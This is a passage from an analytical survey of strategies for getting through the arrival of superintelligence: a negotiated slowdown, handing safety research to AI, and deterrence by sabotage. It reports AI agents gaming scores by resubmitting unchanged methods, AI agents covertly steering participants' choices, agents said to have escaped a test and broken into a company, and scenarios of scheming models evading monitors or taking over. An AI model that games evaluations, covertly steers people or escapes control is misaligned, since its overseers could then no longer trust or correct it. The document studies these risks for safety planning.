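Most people would still experience rapid change during the slowdown. Expert-level AI can do nearly all human work, and factories can produce chips and robots much faster than a human population grows. The AI and robot workforce could therefore double at least once a year, and the economy would grow along with it. In the scenario, US output rises by about 50% in 2032. Machines do about 20% of all work by value that year and about 85% by 2035.

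Governments then have to limit growth. Alexander explains that if the US economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the US economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's within a decade, and the United States could easily crush China. Kokotajlo describes a limit of one doubling a year, which countries enforce through tradable permits for compute. The parties also agree to divide compute and robots, with 35% going to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to everyone else.

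Fees for compute and robot permits pay for a citizens' dividend. Each American adult receives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. People outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years, which the authors call "a concession to political reality" rather than a fair division. The American payment grows from about 38 times the foreign average to more than 100 times, so wealth does not spread as widely as AI does.

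Most Americans no longer have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. Rodriguez and Cox put the share in work at 8% in 2036–37, but the October text shows employment falling from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, so either the figure was revised or the two numbers measure different things. The dividend has also changed since July, when Alexander reported that it would begin at $25,000 in 2033 and reach $1.6 million in 2035.

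The authors say they are uncertain about these figures and confident only that AI will transform the economy. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted in July that any realistic scenario includes 50% growth in one year. The case for slowing down doesn't depend on growth that fast, because AI could be dangerous without making everyone rich. But the forecast does matter for keeping the deal together. Alexander tells people who want faster progress that powerful AI would create enough surplus to satisfy everyone, even at the slower pace. If growth fell short of expectations while AI still took most jobs, voters and governments would have less reason to support the agreement.

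### The argument over publishing AI research

Research transparency has divided readers more clearly than any other principle. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) describes a version in which anyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. The main exceptions are customers' data and the model weights, which even the companies' own researchers could not access directly.

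Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and had recently helped produce a report on the risk of losing control of AI at four leading companies. METR had to justify each question in advance by showing how it related to misalignment. It could ask about known concerns, but not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on anything surprising. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the information, and wider discussion later raised many new considerations.

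With full transparency, outside scientists would not need to know in advance what to look for. Cotra thinks transparency would help people agree on which methods are dangerous, and would then make it almost trivial to check whether companies were using them. Rules could be less precise, because researchers at rival companies would have the expertise and the motive to point out when someone violated the spirit of a rule.

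The slowdown would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a weaker system based on outside auditors, some of them working inside the companies. She believes such a system could achieve a lot but would make it harder to know whether people can trust the resulting AI.

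Another objection is that publication would spread dangerous knowledge. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one participant argued that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. Controlling large data centres would then achieve little. The participant cited the transformer, which Google published and on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success, and proposed legal penalties for sharing new AI research. In another discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a participant noted that transparency is almost the opposite of protecting secrets from hackers. A government that regretted the policy also could not retract what had already been published.

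One author replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the evidence that a system is safe, but was open to a stricter policy if there were enough political support and a way to limit the harm. Others replied that the plan already includes strong measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that about 90% of such progress depends on access to large amounts of compute. In the comments on blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one commenter argued that sudden breakthroughs that need little compute have been rare, but would worry more if there were a reason to expect far more effort to go into finding them under the plan.

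Under the plan, vast numbers of expert-level systems study how AI works from 2035, and the best case is that they invent an entirely new kind of AI. We can infer little from past experience with human researchers about how often these systems would find dangerous shortcuts. The Consortium could ban some lines of research, but transparency means that others might see a dangerous result before anyone could restrict it. The case for publishing everything is therefore much stronger in 2030, when humans still do most of the research, than in 2036. A sensible compromise might be to publish by default but delay the most sensitive results while inspectors from several countries examine them. This would keep some secrets from the public, but it would give an advantage to the governments that received them first, the same problem that secrecy had under the MIRI draft.

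### The authors' odds

The authors don't expect their recommended plan to happen. The October text gives it a 3–15% chance. In July, Rodriguez and Cox reported 5–20% for this plan or something like it. By early August, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate from 15% to 18%, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the company Hugging Face. In the comparison supplement, all five authors who gave estimates rated the race as the most likely path.

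The plan could fail even if the governments adopt it. In the July interview, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% and compared the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". That is close to Ord's estimate of one in six for existential risk from all sources this century. The October text gives a 70–81% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. The remaining 19–30% looks worse than Kokotajlo's figure, though the definitions may differ. Nobody on the team claims that the plan makes the transition safe by ordinary standards.

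Lifland's estimates are a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover and a 42% chance of a great future. If a great future requires avoiding a takeover, then about four in ten of the worlds that avoid a takeover still fall short of a great future. Some of those futures may be tolerable, but the gap is too large for a plan to treat alignment as the whole problem.

### How far the scenario completes the seven steps

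*AI 2040* substantively addresses more of the seven steps than the MIRI draft does, especially how to use the time gained (step 3). It says who would do the alignment research, when they would start and what resources they would have. It is also specific about enforcement (step 2), although *Additional research for Plan A*, the authors' list of open questions, acknowledges that they had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

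Step 1 depends on a US president making the right choice. The authors explain why China might accept the deal, but they assume that the United States will offer it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regretted leaving serious domestic regulation until after the deal, since regulation might be easier to achieve and might make China more willing to join. One reader of the launch post thought that a US government frightened enough to make the deal would probably also take over the AI companies. That would put AI under the control of one government, which the authors hope to prevent through diffusion.

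The test for further progress (step 4) is much less developed than the timetable. Companies would have to make a detailed case that each new system was safe, but the plan sets no threshold for ending the 2035 pause. Provable alignment would be a clear standard if researchers achieved it. Without it, the Consortium would have to judge the evidence while its members faced strong political and economic pressure to end the pause.

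A main strength of this plan is that it begins to deal with misuse, conflict and seizures of power (step 5) long before superintelligence arrives. Under the plan, several countries have advanced AI, the public can see how companies train it, and the parties limit differences in growth. This still depends on governments accepting the agreed shares even when they could gain by breaking the deal.

On final authority (step 6), Alexander expects each country to choose its own AI systems' values or let companies and individuals choose. The systems would then settle conflicts by bargaining. This avoids a single ruler, but countries with more compute and robots would presumably have more bargaining power, so the shares governments agree on in the early 2030s could shape the distribution of power for a very long time.

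Aligned AI would provide lasting safety (step 7) by preventing human decisions that threaten it, such as breaking an agreement or launching a nuclear attack. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, observes that the authors seem careful not to say that transferring control to AI would be wise. After the transfer, people could no longer shut the systems down if they had hidden goals. The risk in every later century would therefore depend on whether the people who approved the transfer in 2040 had judged the systems correctly.

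## Using a lead over rivals to have AI do the safety research

*AI 2040* says its proposed slowdown probably won't happen, and the MIRI halt would require even more of governments. A careful developer or government may therefore have to manage without a long agreement. One strategy is to use a temporary lead over rivals. The leader builds AI that is just capable enough to take over safety research, stops making it more capable, and uses most of the remaining lead to make it trustworthy. That AI then does most of the work of making its successors safe.

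The best argument for using a lead this way is that the alternatives may be worse. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) argues that fully understanding alignment could take many years, and that developers can't count on waiting that long when regulation is weak, competition is strong and the possible benefits are immense. AI can also make a short lead more useful. If it speeds up safety research twentyfold, six months is enough for ten years of research at the old pace. Humans may also end up relying on AI whatever they intend, in which case it is better to plan the handoff than to let it happen by accident. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs* (2026) argues that, as AI improves, keeping decisions away from it becomes uncompetitive and then infeasible.

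People who worry about AI have long disagreed about this idea. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* includes "successful-but-careful AI projects" among its four main interventions, but acknowledges that many of its readers assume such projects do more harm than good. A careful company has to race to get a lead, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

### Greenblatt's five plans

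How long a leader can spend on safety depends on who is willing to act. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of political will. Ryan Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040*, a detailed version of his Plan A.

| Plan | Political will | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead and spends it on safety | 1–3 years |
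| C | The leading company is willing to spend its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company cares, but has little support | Limited compute and staff |
| E | Almost nobody makes an effort | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives his estimate for Plan D as about 45% and describes that plan as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. These are tentative personal judgements, but they explain why someone might prefer an agreement and still work on a handoff. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, since a plan that needs less political will is more likely to get the chance to work.

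The few supporters of Plan D have modest options. *Ten people on the inside* recommends starting now to develop safety techniques that a company could use on a low budget. It also suggests that a responsible company that is behind an irresponsible one should perhaps focus on safety research that the leader can adopt. Plan E has no safety programme to improve, so the priority is to increase political will.

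### What a leader would do with its lead

Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, published on the blog of the nonprofit Redwood Research in January 2025, gives advice to an imaginary responsible company called Magma. Magma should scale up its AI aggressively until the AI meaningfully speeds up AI research. Before then, it should spend most of its safety resources on warning others about the risks, getting ready to obtain safety research from AI, and preparing extremely strong security. Clymer accepts three outcomes. Magma could develop AI that it can trust to replace its human safety researchers, help bring about a long coordinated pause, or give up its place at the frontier, which he calls self-destruction.

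The advice to scale aggressively is the most doubtful part of Clymer's plan. A company that falls behind has little say over how the most capable AI is built, but scaling fast also leaves less time for the preparation Clymer wants. Scaling fast makes sense only if Magma would actually stop at the chosen point, and a company with investors and competitors will find it hardest to stop when it is ahead.

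Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen worked out Plan C in more detail in an alignment roadmap for *AI 2040*, which *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They assume that the leader is between one and twelve months ahead. The company goes through four phases:

1. It prepares until AI makes its research labour about three times as productive.
2. It takes seriously the possibility that its AI is deceiving it, while getting as much useful safety work from the AI as it can.
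3. It pauses when its AI has the minimum general capability for a handoff, then works on making that AI trustworthy and better at safety research.
4. It hands over. AI now develops its own successors, deals with outside threats and makes the strategic decisions.

The company needs to keep some of its lead after the third phase, because the AI will also need time to make its successors safe. Greenblatt and Larsen choose the minimum capability as the stopping point because a more capable assistant gets more done in each month of lead, but the danger grows quickly beyond that level. They would stop earlier if the company had a long lead. They also see a case for matching China's pace if Chinese developers depend mainly on leaked American models, because the leader would lose almost none of its lead by slowing down if its rival slowed down too.

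The roadmap is a rough draft, and it says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome. It also says that real companies will probably behave less sensibly than the plan calls for, passing the important thresholds too quickly and handing over to AI by default once people can no longer keep up.

In a national project, a government would decide how to use the lead. In Barnett and Scher's version, the United States builds advanced AI first and uses it to control AI development worldwide. The government could combine the chips and staff of several companies and protect them better, and it would not have to race the American company in second place. But its lead would be the country's lead over China, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months in 2025. Greenblatt's Plan B assumes a lead of one to three years, so the government would have to lengthen its lead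 through secrecy, export controls or sabotage.

Each of those steps would give China more reason to fear the project, which helps explain why Barnett and Scher rate the project's risk of war as high. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* observes that, of the four scenarios in Barnett and Scher's report, the halt depends on the fewest conditions. The national project requires the government to win a race, solve alignment during it and then use its unmatched power well.

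AI companies have moved towards automated research without waiting for any of these plans. Google DeepMind's approach of April 2025 concentrates on technical defences against misuse and misalignment, and relies on AI improving without large sudden jumps. OpenAI wants to build an "automated AI researcher". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) says such a system could design new kinds of AI model and improve the alignment of its successors. Anthropic expects to delegate important work to automated researchers of about human level. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, report that leading companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

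### How each generation would align the next

The handoff works as a chain of AI systems, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first one Agent 0. Agent 0 and human researchers study how to align a more capable Agent 1. They combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2. Humans do a smaller share of the work with each new agent.

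The plan depends on Agent 0 being trustworthy. For early systems, Anthropic proposes training a model, examining it with many different tests, and returning to an earlier stage of training whenever a test reveals signs of misalignment. The developer repeats this until the signs stop. Anthropic believes that half a dozen well-made tests should catch any dangerous misalignment in systems of about human level, even though no single test is reliable.

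How much a pass is worth depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose that a fraction m of training attempts produce a misaligned model, that the tests catch a fraction d of these, and that every aligned model passes. The chance that a model which passes is misaligned is then:

m(1 − d) / [m(1 − d) + (1 − m)]

If tests catch 95% of misaligned models, a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being misaligned when half of all attempts produce misaligned models, but a 31% chance when nine in ten do. Repeating the attempts can also make the tests less reliable, since the developer may end up selecting a model that happens to get past them. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and expects the whole approach to start failing once AI is much better than humans at reasoning.

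Honesty would not be enough either, because an AI that never deceives anyone could still have poor judgement about which research matters. Greenblatt wants people to defer to an AI only once it is aligned, wise and competent enough that its successors will be even more so. Human researchers would have to find out before the handoff whether the AI meets that standard.

People must also be able to check the work. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks, whose answers experts can verify (such as proving a theorem), from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard. Alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks, and people's judgement of the hardest ones is systematically flawed. For example, researchers cannot safely test whether a powerful AI would cause a disaster by giving it the chance, so they have to use indirect tests and then judge how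 well the results predict its real behaviour.

They also have to combine the evidence, which can go wrong even if every individual study is right. Suppose people start with a 50% chance that Agent 1 is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI behaves, and that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence at all. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. (The figures are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues use a similar case of ten papers with a shared assumption.)

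This argument holds even if the agents don't sabotage anything. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, and copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots. Human scientists make errors too, but in most fields they can discover an error through a failure and then correct it.

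The need for people to check AI's work also limits how much time it can save. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the bottleneck near the point of handoff. Smarter AI would not then produce more usable research, because people could not keep up with it. The twentyfold gain in the example above applies only to work that people can check twenty times faster or are willing to trust unchecked.

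Finally, every generation of AI in the chain has to be trustworthy. If each new generation has a 95% chance of being trustworthy given that the last one was, the chance that ten generations in a row are trustworthy is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The true figure could be higher, since more capable agents might find and correct earlier mistakes, or lower, since one flawed theory could affect every generation.

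Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to get reliable judgement from AI. Developers could train it on questions people can answer and hope the skill carries over to questions they can't, but people can't measure how well it carries over unless they can already judge the harder questions. Developers could also divide a hard judgement into parts people can check, but they would still have to combine the parts, whose errors may be related. Nobody has shown that either method works for an overall safety assessment.

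### What automated researchers have achieved

AI can already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and invented facts. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score from a separate evaluator. The agents could build on one another's results, but they could not use test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

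The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across three to five tests, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

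For all ten faults, the leading method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

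The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop each idea but could not test and revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude only that agents can supply promising methods in large numbers for people to refine. More surprisingly, starting the agents from a human idea made no measurable difference. Even so, people had chosen the faults, built the tests and set the rules, and those tasks involve most of the fuzzy judgement.

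A second experiment was closer to a real handoff, because the model doing the research was slightly less capable than the one it was training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, while the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the best attempt was selected using the same audit that provided its final score, which probably inflated that score. The audit also covered only those ten faults, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet could make a stronger successor safe in general.

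Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods they report came from cheating, but they note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The low rate is therefore weak evidence about systems that would try to hide what they were doing.

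Open-ended research has gone less well. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and newer models may do better, but this pattern is what we would expect from the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. It is also mildly reassuring that experts who knew the questions well could tell the work was not good enough, although there may be no such experts after a handoff.

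Companies are already relying on work that people mostly don't check. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise. On the company's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review around 50. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the rate of flags that people see no more than about one transcript in a million.

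Most of the 999,999 transcripts are presumably too routine to need human attention, but that figure does mean that people's confidence in the research depends on AI monitors, which may share blind spots with the agents they watch. People still make the major decisions about training and release. But Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option their AI agent was covertly favouring, so those decisions may not be independent.

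The pressure to remove people from the work will probably increase. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input. Making the AI twice as fast would therefore shorten a session by only 10%, while removing the wait would shorten it by 80%. The strategy relies on the leading company to be careful, but a company a few months ahead of its rivals would find it hard to refuse that speedup.

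### Where the strategy stops

A handoff is clearly easier to start (step 1), because one company or government can begin without anyone else's consent. But it gives up most of step 2, because nothing limits what rivals do and the leader has to enforce its own pause. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the leader is using its lead for safety as promised. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment of a company's automated research so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on how much compute went to safety was dropped partway through.

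The strategy is most specific about how to use the time gained (step 3), since its whole purpose is to produce safety research. Its test for further progress (step 4) is incomplete, because the roadmap identifies the capability at which to pause but no level of risk at which the company must refuse to continue. Greenblatt and Larsen expect the company to sometimes proceed despite substantial danger, without knowing precisely how large it is, because a less careful rival might otherwise get there first. A leader with two months left may have to accept evidence that it would reject if it had ten years. Clymer's third outcome, giving up the race, is the only answer for a company that can't make its AI safe in time, and Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives are very unlikely to choose it.

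The roadmap describes four ways the AI might then prevent anyone from building misaligned superintelligence. It could give competitors an alignment method cheap enough that they would use it, stay ahead of them, help bring in regulation that restrains them, or stop them by sabotage. The last category includes the leading company taking over the world. If competitors adopt the method, many companies will have powerful AI that does what they want, and misuse and conflict (step 5) will become serious problems. The other routes could leave one company or government with overwhelming power, and the roadmap does not say who should control it (step 6). A national project would leave the same question unanswered, with a state holding the power instead of a company.

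In the roadmap, lasting safety (step 7) is left to the AI, and the people inside the leading project no longer need an overall strategy after the handoff because the AI will make one. The AI would still face competitors, possibly only weeks behind, while trying to align successors more capable than itself. If its alignment method were slow or expensive, competitors in a hurry would probably not use it, and the careful company would have made only its own AI safe.

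## Deterring rivals by sabotage and building stronger defences

A company or country that plans to use its lead to work on safety assumes that its rivals will let it keep that lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, assumes instead that states will attack any project that might give a rival sole control of superintelligence. It proposes using the threat of attack to restrain such projects. Another strategy is to accept that dangerous AI will probably spread and to make society harder to damage. Governments could begin either strategy without a treaty.

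### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it could dominate China and perhaps disarm China's nuclear forces. If it loses control, everyone's survival is in danger, including China's. China therefore has good reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and the United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese one. If each side knows that the other can and will do this, neither gains by trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

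Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM rivals sabotage an AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to US efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They add that MAIM can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because a developer only has to expect that someone will sabotage its project.

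The theory is also an argument against a national project to win the race. In one of the paper's scenarios, a US "Manhattan Project" outpaces China and keeps control of its AI, but does not reach superintelligence. China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

Rivals could respond to a threatening project in increasingly drastic ways:

1. Spies gather information about the project.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly sabotage it, for example by degrading a training run.
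3. Hackers openly attack data centres or their power supplies.
4. Armed forces physically attack the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Escalating gradually gives the other side several chances to back down. To keep the standoff stable, governments would tell each other in advance which activities would provoke which response, and develop reliable methods of sabotage. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They would also watch each other closely enough to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. AI-assisted inspections might later replace some of the spying.

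Barnett and Scher assess a broader version of this scenario, which they call Threat of Sabotage. Their main condition for stability amounts to an inequality:

time to detect a bid + time to disable it < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. States could detect such attempts sooner by letting each other monitor their AI projects, much as the Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly over each other's territory. They could also lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories. But once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout may be quick even with little compute. States might then have to delete those systems, and proving that no copies remained would be difficult.

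### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Threats of sabotage do not deter terrorists, so the paper's second part is nonproliferation. Governments would track AI chips and license their export, companies would protect model weights from theft, and developers would build in safeguards against dangerous uses. This conflicts with deterrence because, as Barnett and Scher point out, AI projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to spy on and sabotage them. It is hard to see how a company could deliberately aim for that level, and the measures needed to reach it would keep changing as AI helps both attackers and defenders.

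The third part, competitiveness, means growing stronger through AI without trying to monopolise superintelligence. It includes making AI chips domestically rather than depending on Taiwan, securing the supply of military drones, writing laws for AI agents and managing the effects of automation. A state that can prosper this way has less reason to risk a bid for dominance. However, the general-purpose progress that helps an economy also brings AI closer to automating AI research, so rivals would find it hard to tell permitted competition from a forbidden bid for monopoly.

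### Whether a threat of sabotage would work

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that rivals might not detect a bid for superintelligence in time. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but progress also depends on algorithms and data. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 surprised senior US officials. Research takes place at many companies and sites, and a government can spread false information about its progress. Spying on a rival's project can also help a state copy it, which speeds up the race.

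An intelligence agency might miss a real bid or mistake a harmless project for one. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid, and that an agency detects nine in ten real bids but raises a false alarm in one in ten innocent cases. About two in three alarms would be false. Arnold worries that a state would act on a doubtful alarm anyway, because it would rather risk a conflict than permanent domination. Its rival would know this and might attack first.

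Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's proposals for communication and inspection would reduce them. They have a point, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which takes seriously the risk of escalation under deterrence, agrees that a race also raises that risk. But the reply shows only that MAIM may be better than an uncontrolled race. A treaty that began with inspections would address the same problem without first relying on threats.

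David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI draft treaty, argues that the case for inspections is circular. States are supposed to obtain transparency by threatening sabotage, but they need transparency to know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but that would be blackmail, and other states would have reason to resist it. He makes this argument in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives his own views rather than the institute's.

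Where to draw the red line is just as contentious. Hendrycks proposes an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could react, since an intelligence explosion might follow too quickly to stop. Developers could also approach the line in steps so small that no single one justifies an attack. This might look like the rise during 2026 in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, when no particular day stood out as the moment to intervene.

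Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time for sabotage. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. US generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The example shows that vague threats can deter, but a gradual change in who does the research inside a company is much easier to miss or deny than a national blackout.

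Even a timely attack might not achieve enough. If hackers corrupt a training run, the developer loses some time but can go back to an earlier saved version. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic because advanced AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

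Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a further problem. A state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. A simple model makes the difficulty clear. Let V be the value of winning, p the chance that sabotage stops the project for good, L any punishment beyond the loss of the project, and c the cost of trying. Trying is worthwhile if:

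(1 − p)V > pL + c

Suppose V is 100 and c is 5. Without additional punishment, sabotage has to work more than 95% of the time to deter the state. If the punishment is as large as the prize, the threshold falls to 47.5%, but a punishment that large would probably mean war. Cautious leaders might give up sooner than the formula implies, while leaders who expect a rival to win if they stop might continue for longer.

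Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't prevent every bid. The threat of sabotage makes a state spend resources on protection and encourages it to use less dangerous research methods. A state that ignores repeated warnings also reveals its intentions. These are good reasons to expect a slowdown, but they do not show that MAIM could hold back a determined state for long.

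Governments would also have to understand the threat before it could restrain them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states will have the necessary foresight. *Against racing to AGI* similarly objects that MAIM can work only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks are routine work for intelligence agencies and cyber commands, and that norms will change as the dangers become clearer. But even if one side's agencies are ready to attack, the other side's leaders may not recognise a warning.

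Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under Threat of Sabotage as high, the risks of losing control and bad lock-in as moderate, and the risk of misuse as low. They therefore consider Threat of Sabotage safer than a US national project in some respects, but no less likely to lead to war.

### Making society harder to damage

Stronger defences can help without threatening anyone. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that some uses of AI reduce existential risk and that people can bring them forward by months or even years. They could collect training data, create performance tests, persuade companies to devote compute to a protective tool, or make the tool easier to adopt. A small difference in timing could matter a great deal. Reliable screening of orders for genetic material may prevent a disaster if laboratories have it before AI can help terrorists design a pandemic virus, but the same screening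 would be too late a year later.

Some of these tools defend against particular attacks. AI could improve information security, making it harder for criminals to steal a powerful model or for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. It could also detect a new disease early enough to contain it. Other tools would help people decide what to do. If both governments trusted an AI forecasting system because of its record, they might agree more closely on how soon superintelligence could arrive. An AI negotiator could examine each side's private information in confidence and look for a deal both would accept. A structured transparency system could check whether a laboratory was making a weapon, without revealing the laboratory's other work.

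Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents with threats that nobody could withdraw. The case for speeding up pathogen detection, which gives attackers little help, is therefore stronger than the case for speeding up automated enforcement or commitment tools.

Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, see resilience as part of national strategy. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem, so the value a country gets from AI will depend partly on how well the country limits the losses. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Their reasoning resembles Cold War thinking that a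 country able to survive a first strike had less need to launch one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

That approach conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavily protecting a project could look like a step towards dominance. A government could still protect hospitals, water supplies and food production without alarming its rivals. Protecting its most advanced data centres would be more provocative unless the government let foreign inspectors see what the centres were being used for.

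Defence works better against some dangers than others:

| Danger | How defence could help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on up-to-date software | AI finds flaws and developers fix them quickly | Attackers may find a flaw first |
| Attacks on power and water systems | Backups and isolation limit the damage | Operators are often slow to update old equipment |
| Engineered pandemics | Screening and early detection stop some attacks | One success could be catastrophic |
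| Misaligned superintelligence | Strong security may delay its escape | It could invent attacks that nobody anticipated |
| Seizure of power by those in charge | Transparency may expose it early | They may control the defences |

Society can absorb many failures of defence if each does limited damage and people can recover before the next one, but it can't recover from extinction. Even if defences stop 99% of attempts to cause a catastrophic pandemic, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on protective technology because it would have to work in every area where AI could help someone cause a catastrophe. Terrorists who are willing to die are also hard to deter, so defenders have to block their attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that attackers will have the advantage in biology and critical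 infrastructure, so it relies on nonproliferation as well as defence.

### What could follow the standoff

MAIM plausibly explains how a plan could begin (step 1), since states already spy on each other and can prepare sabotage without an agreement. It also offers a means of enforcement (step 2), though an unreliable one. Its largest omission is a plan for using the time gained (step 3). Barnett and Scher point out that even if the United States and China stopped seeking dominance, they might rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. A long standoff could even make alignment harder. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that states would want AI that strongly favours them and polices their rivals, which is a poor starting point for AI that everyone could trust.

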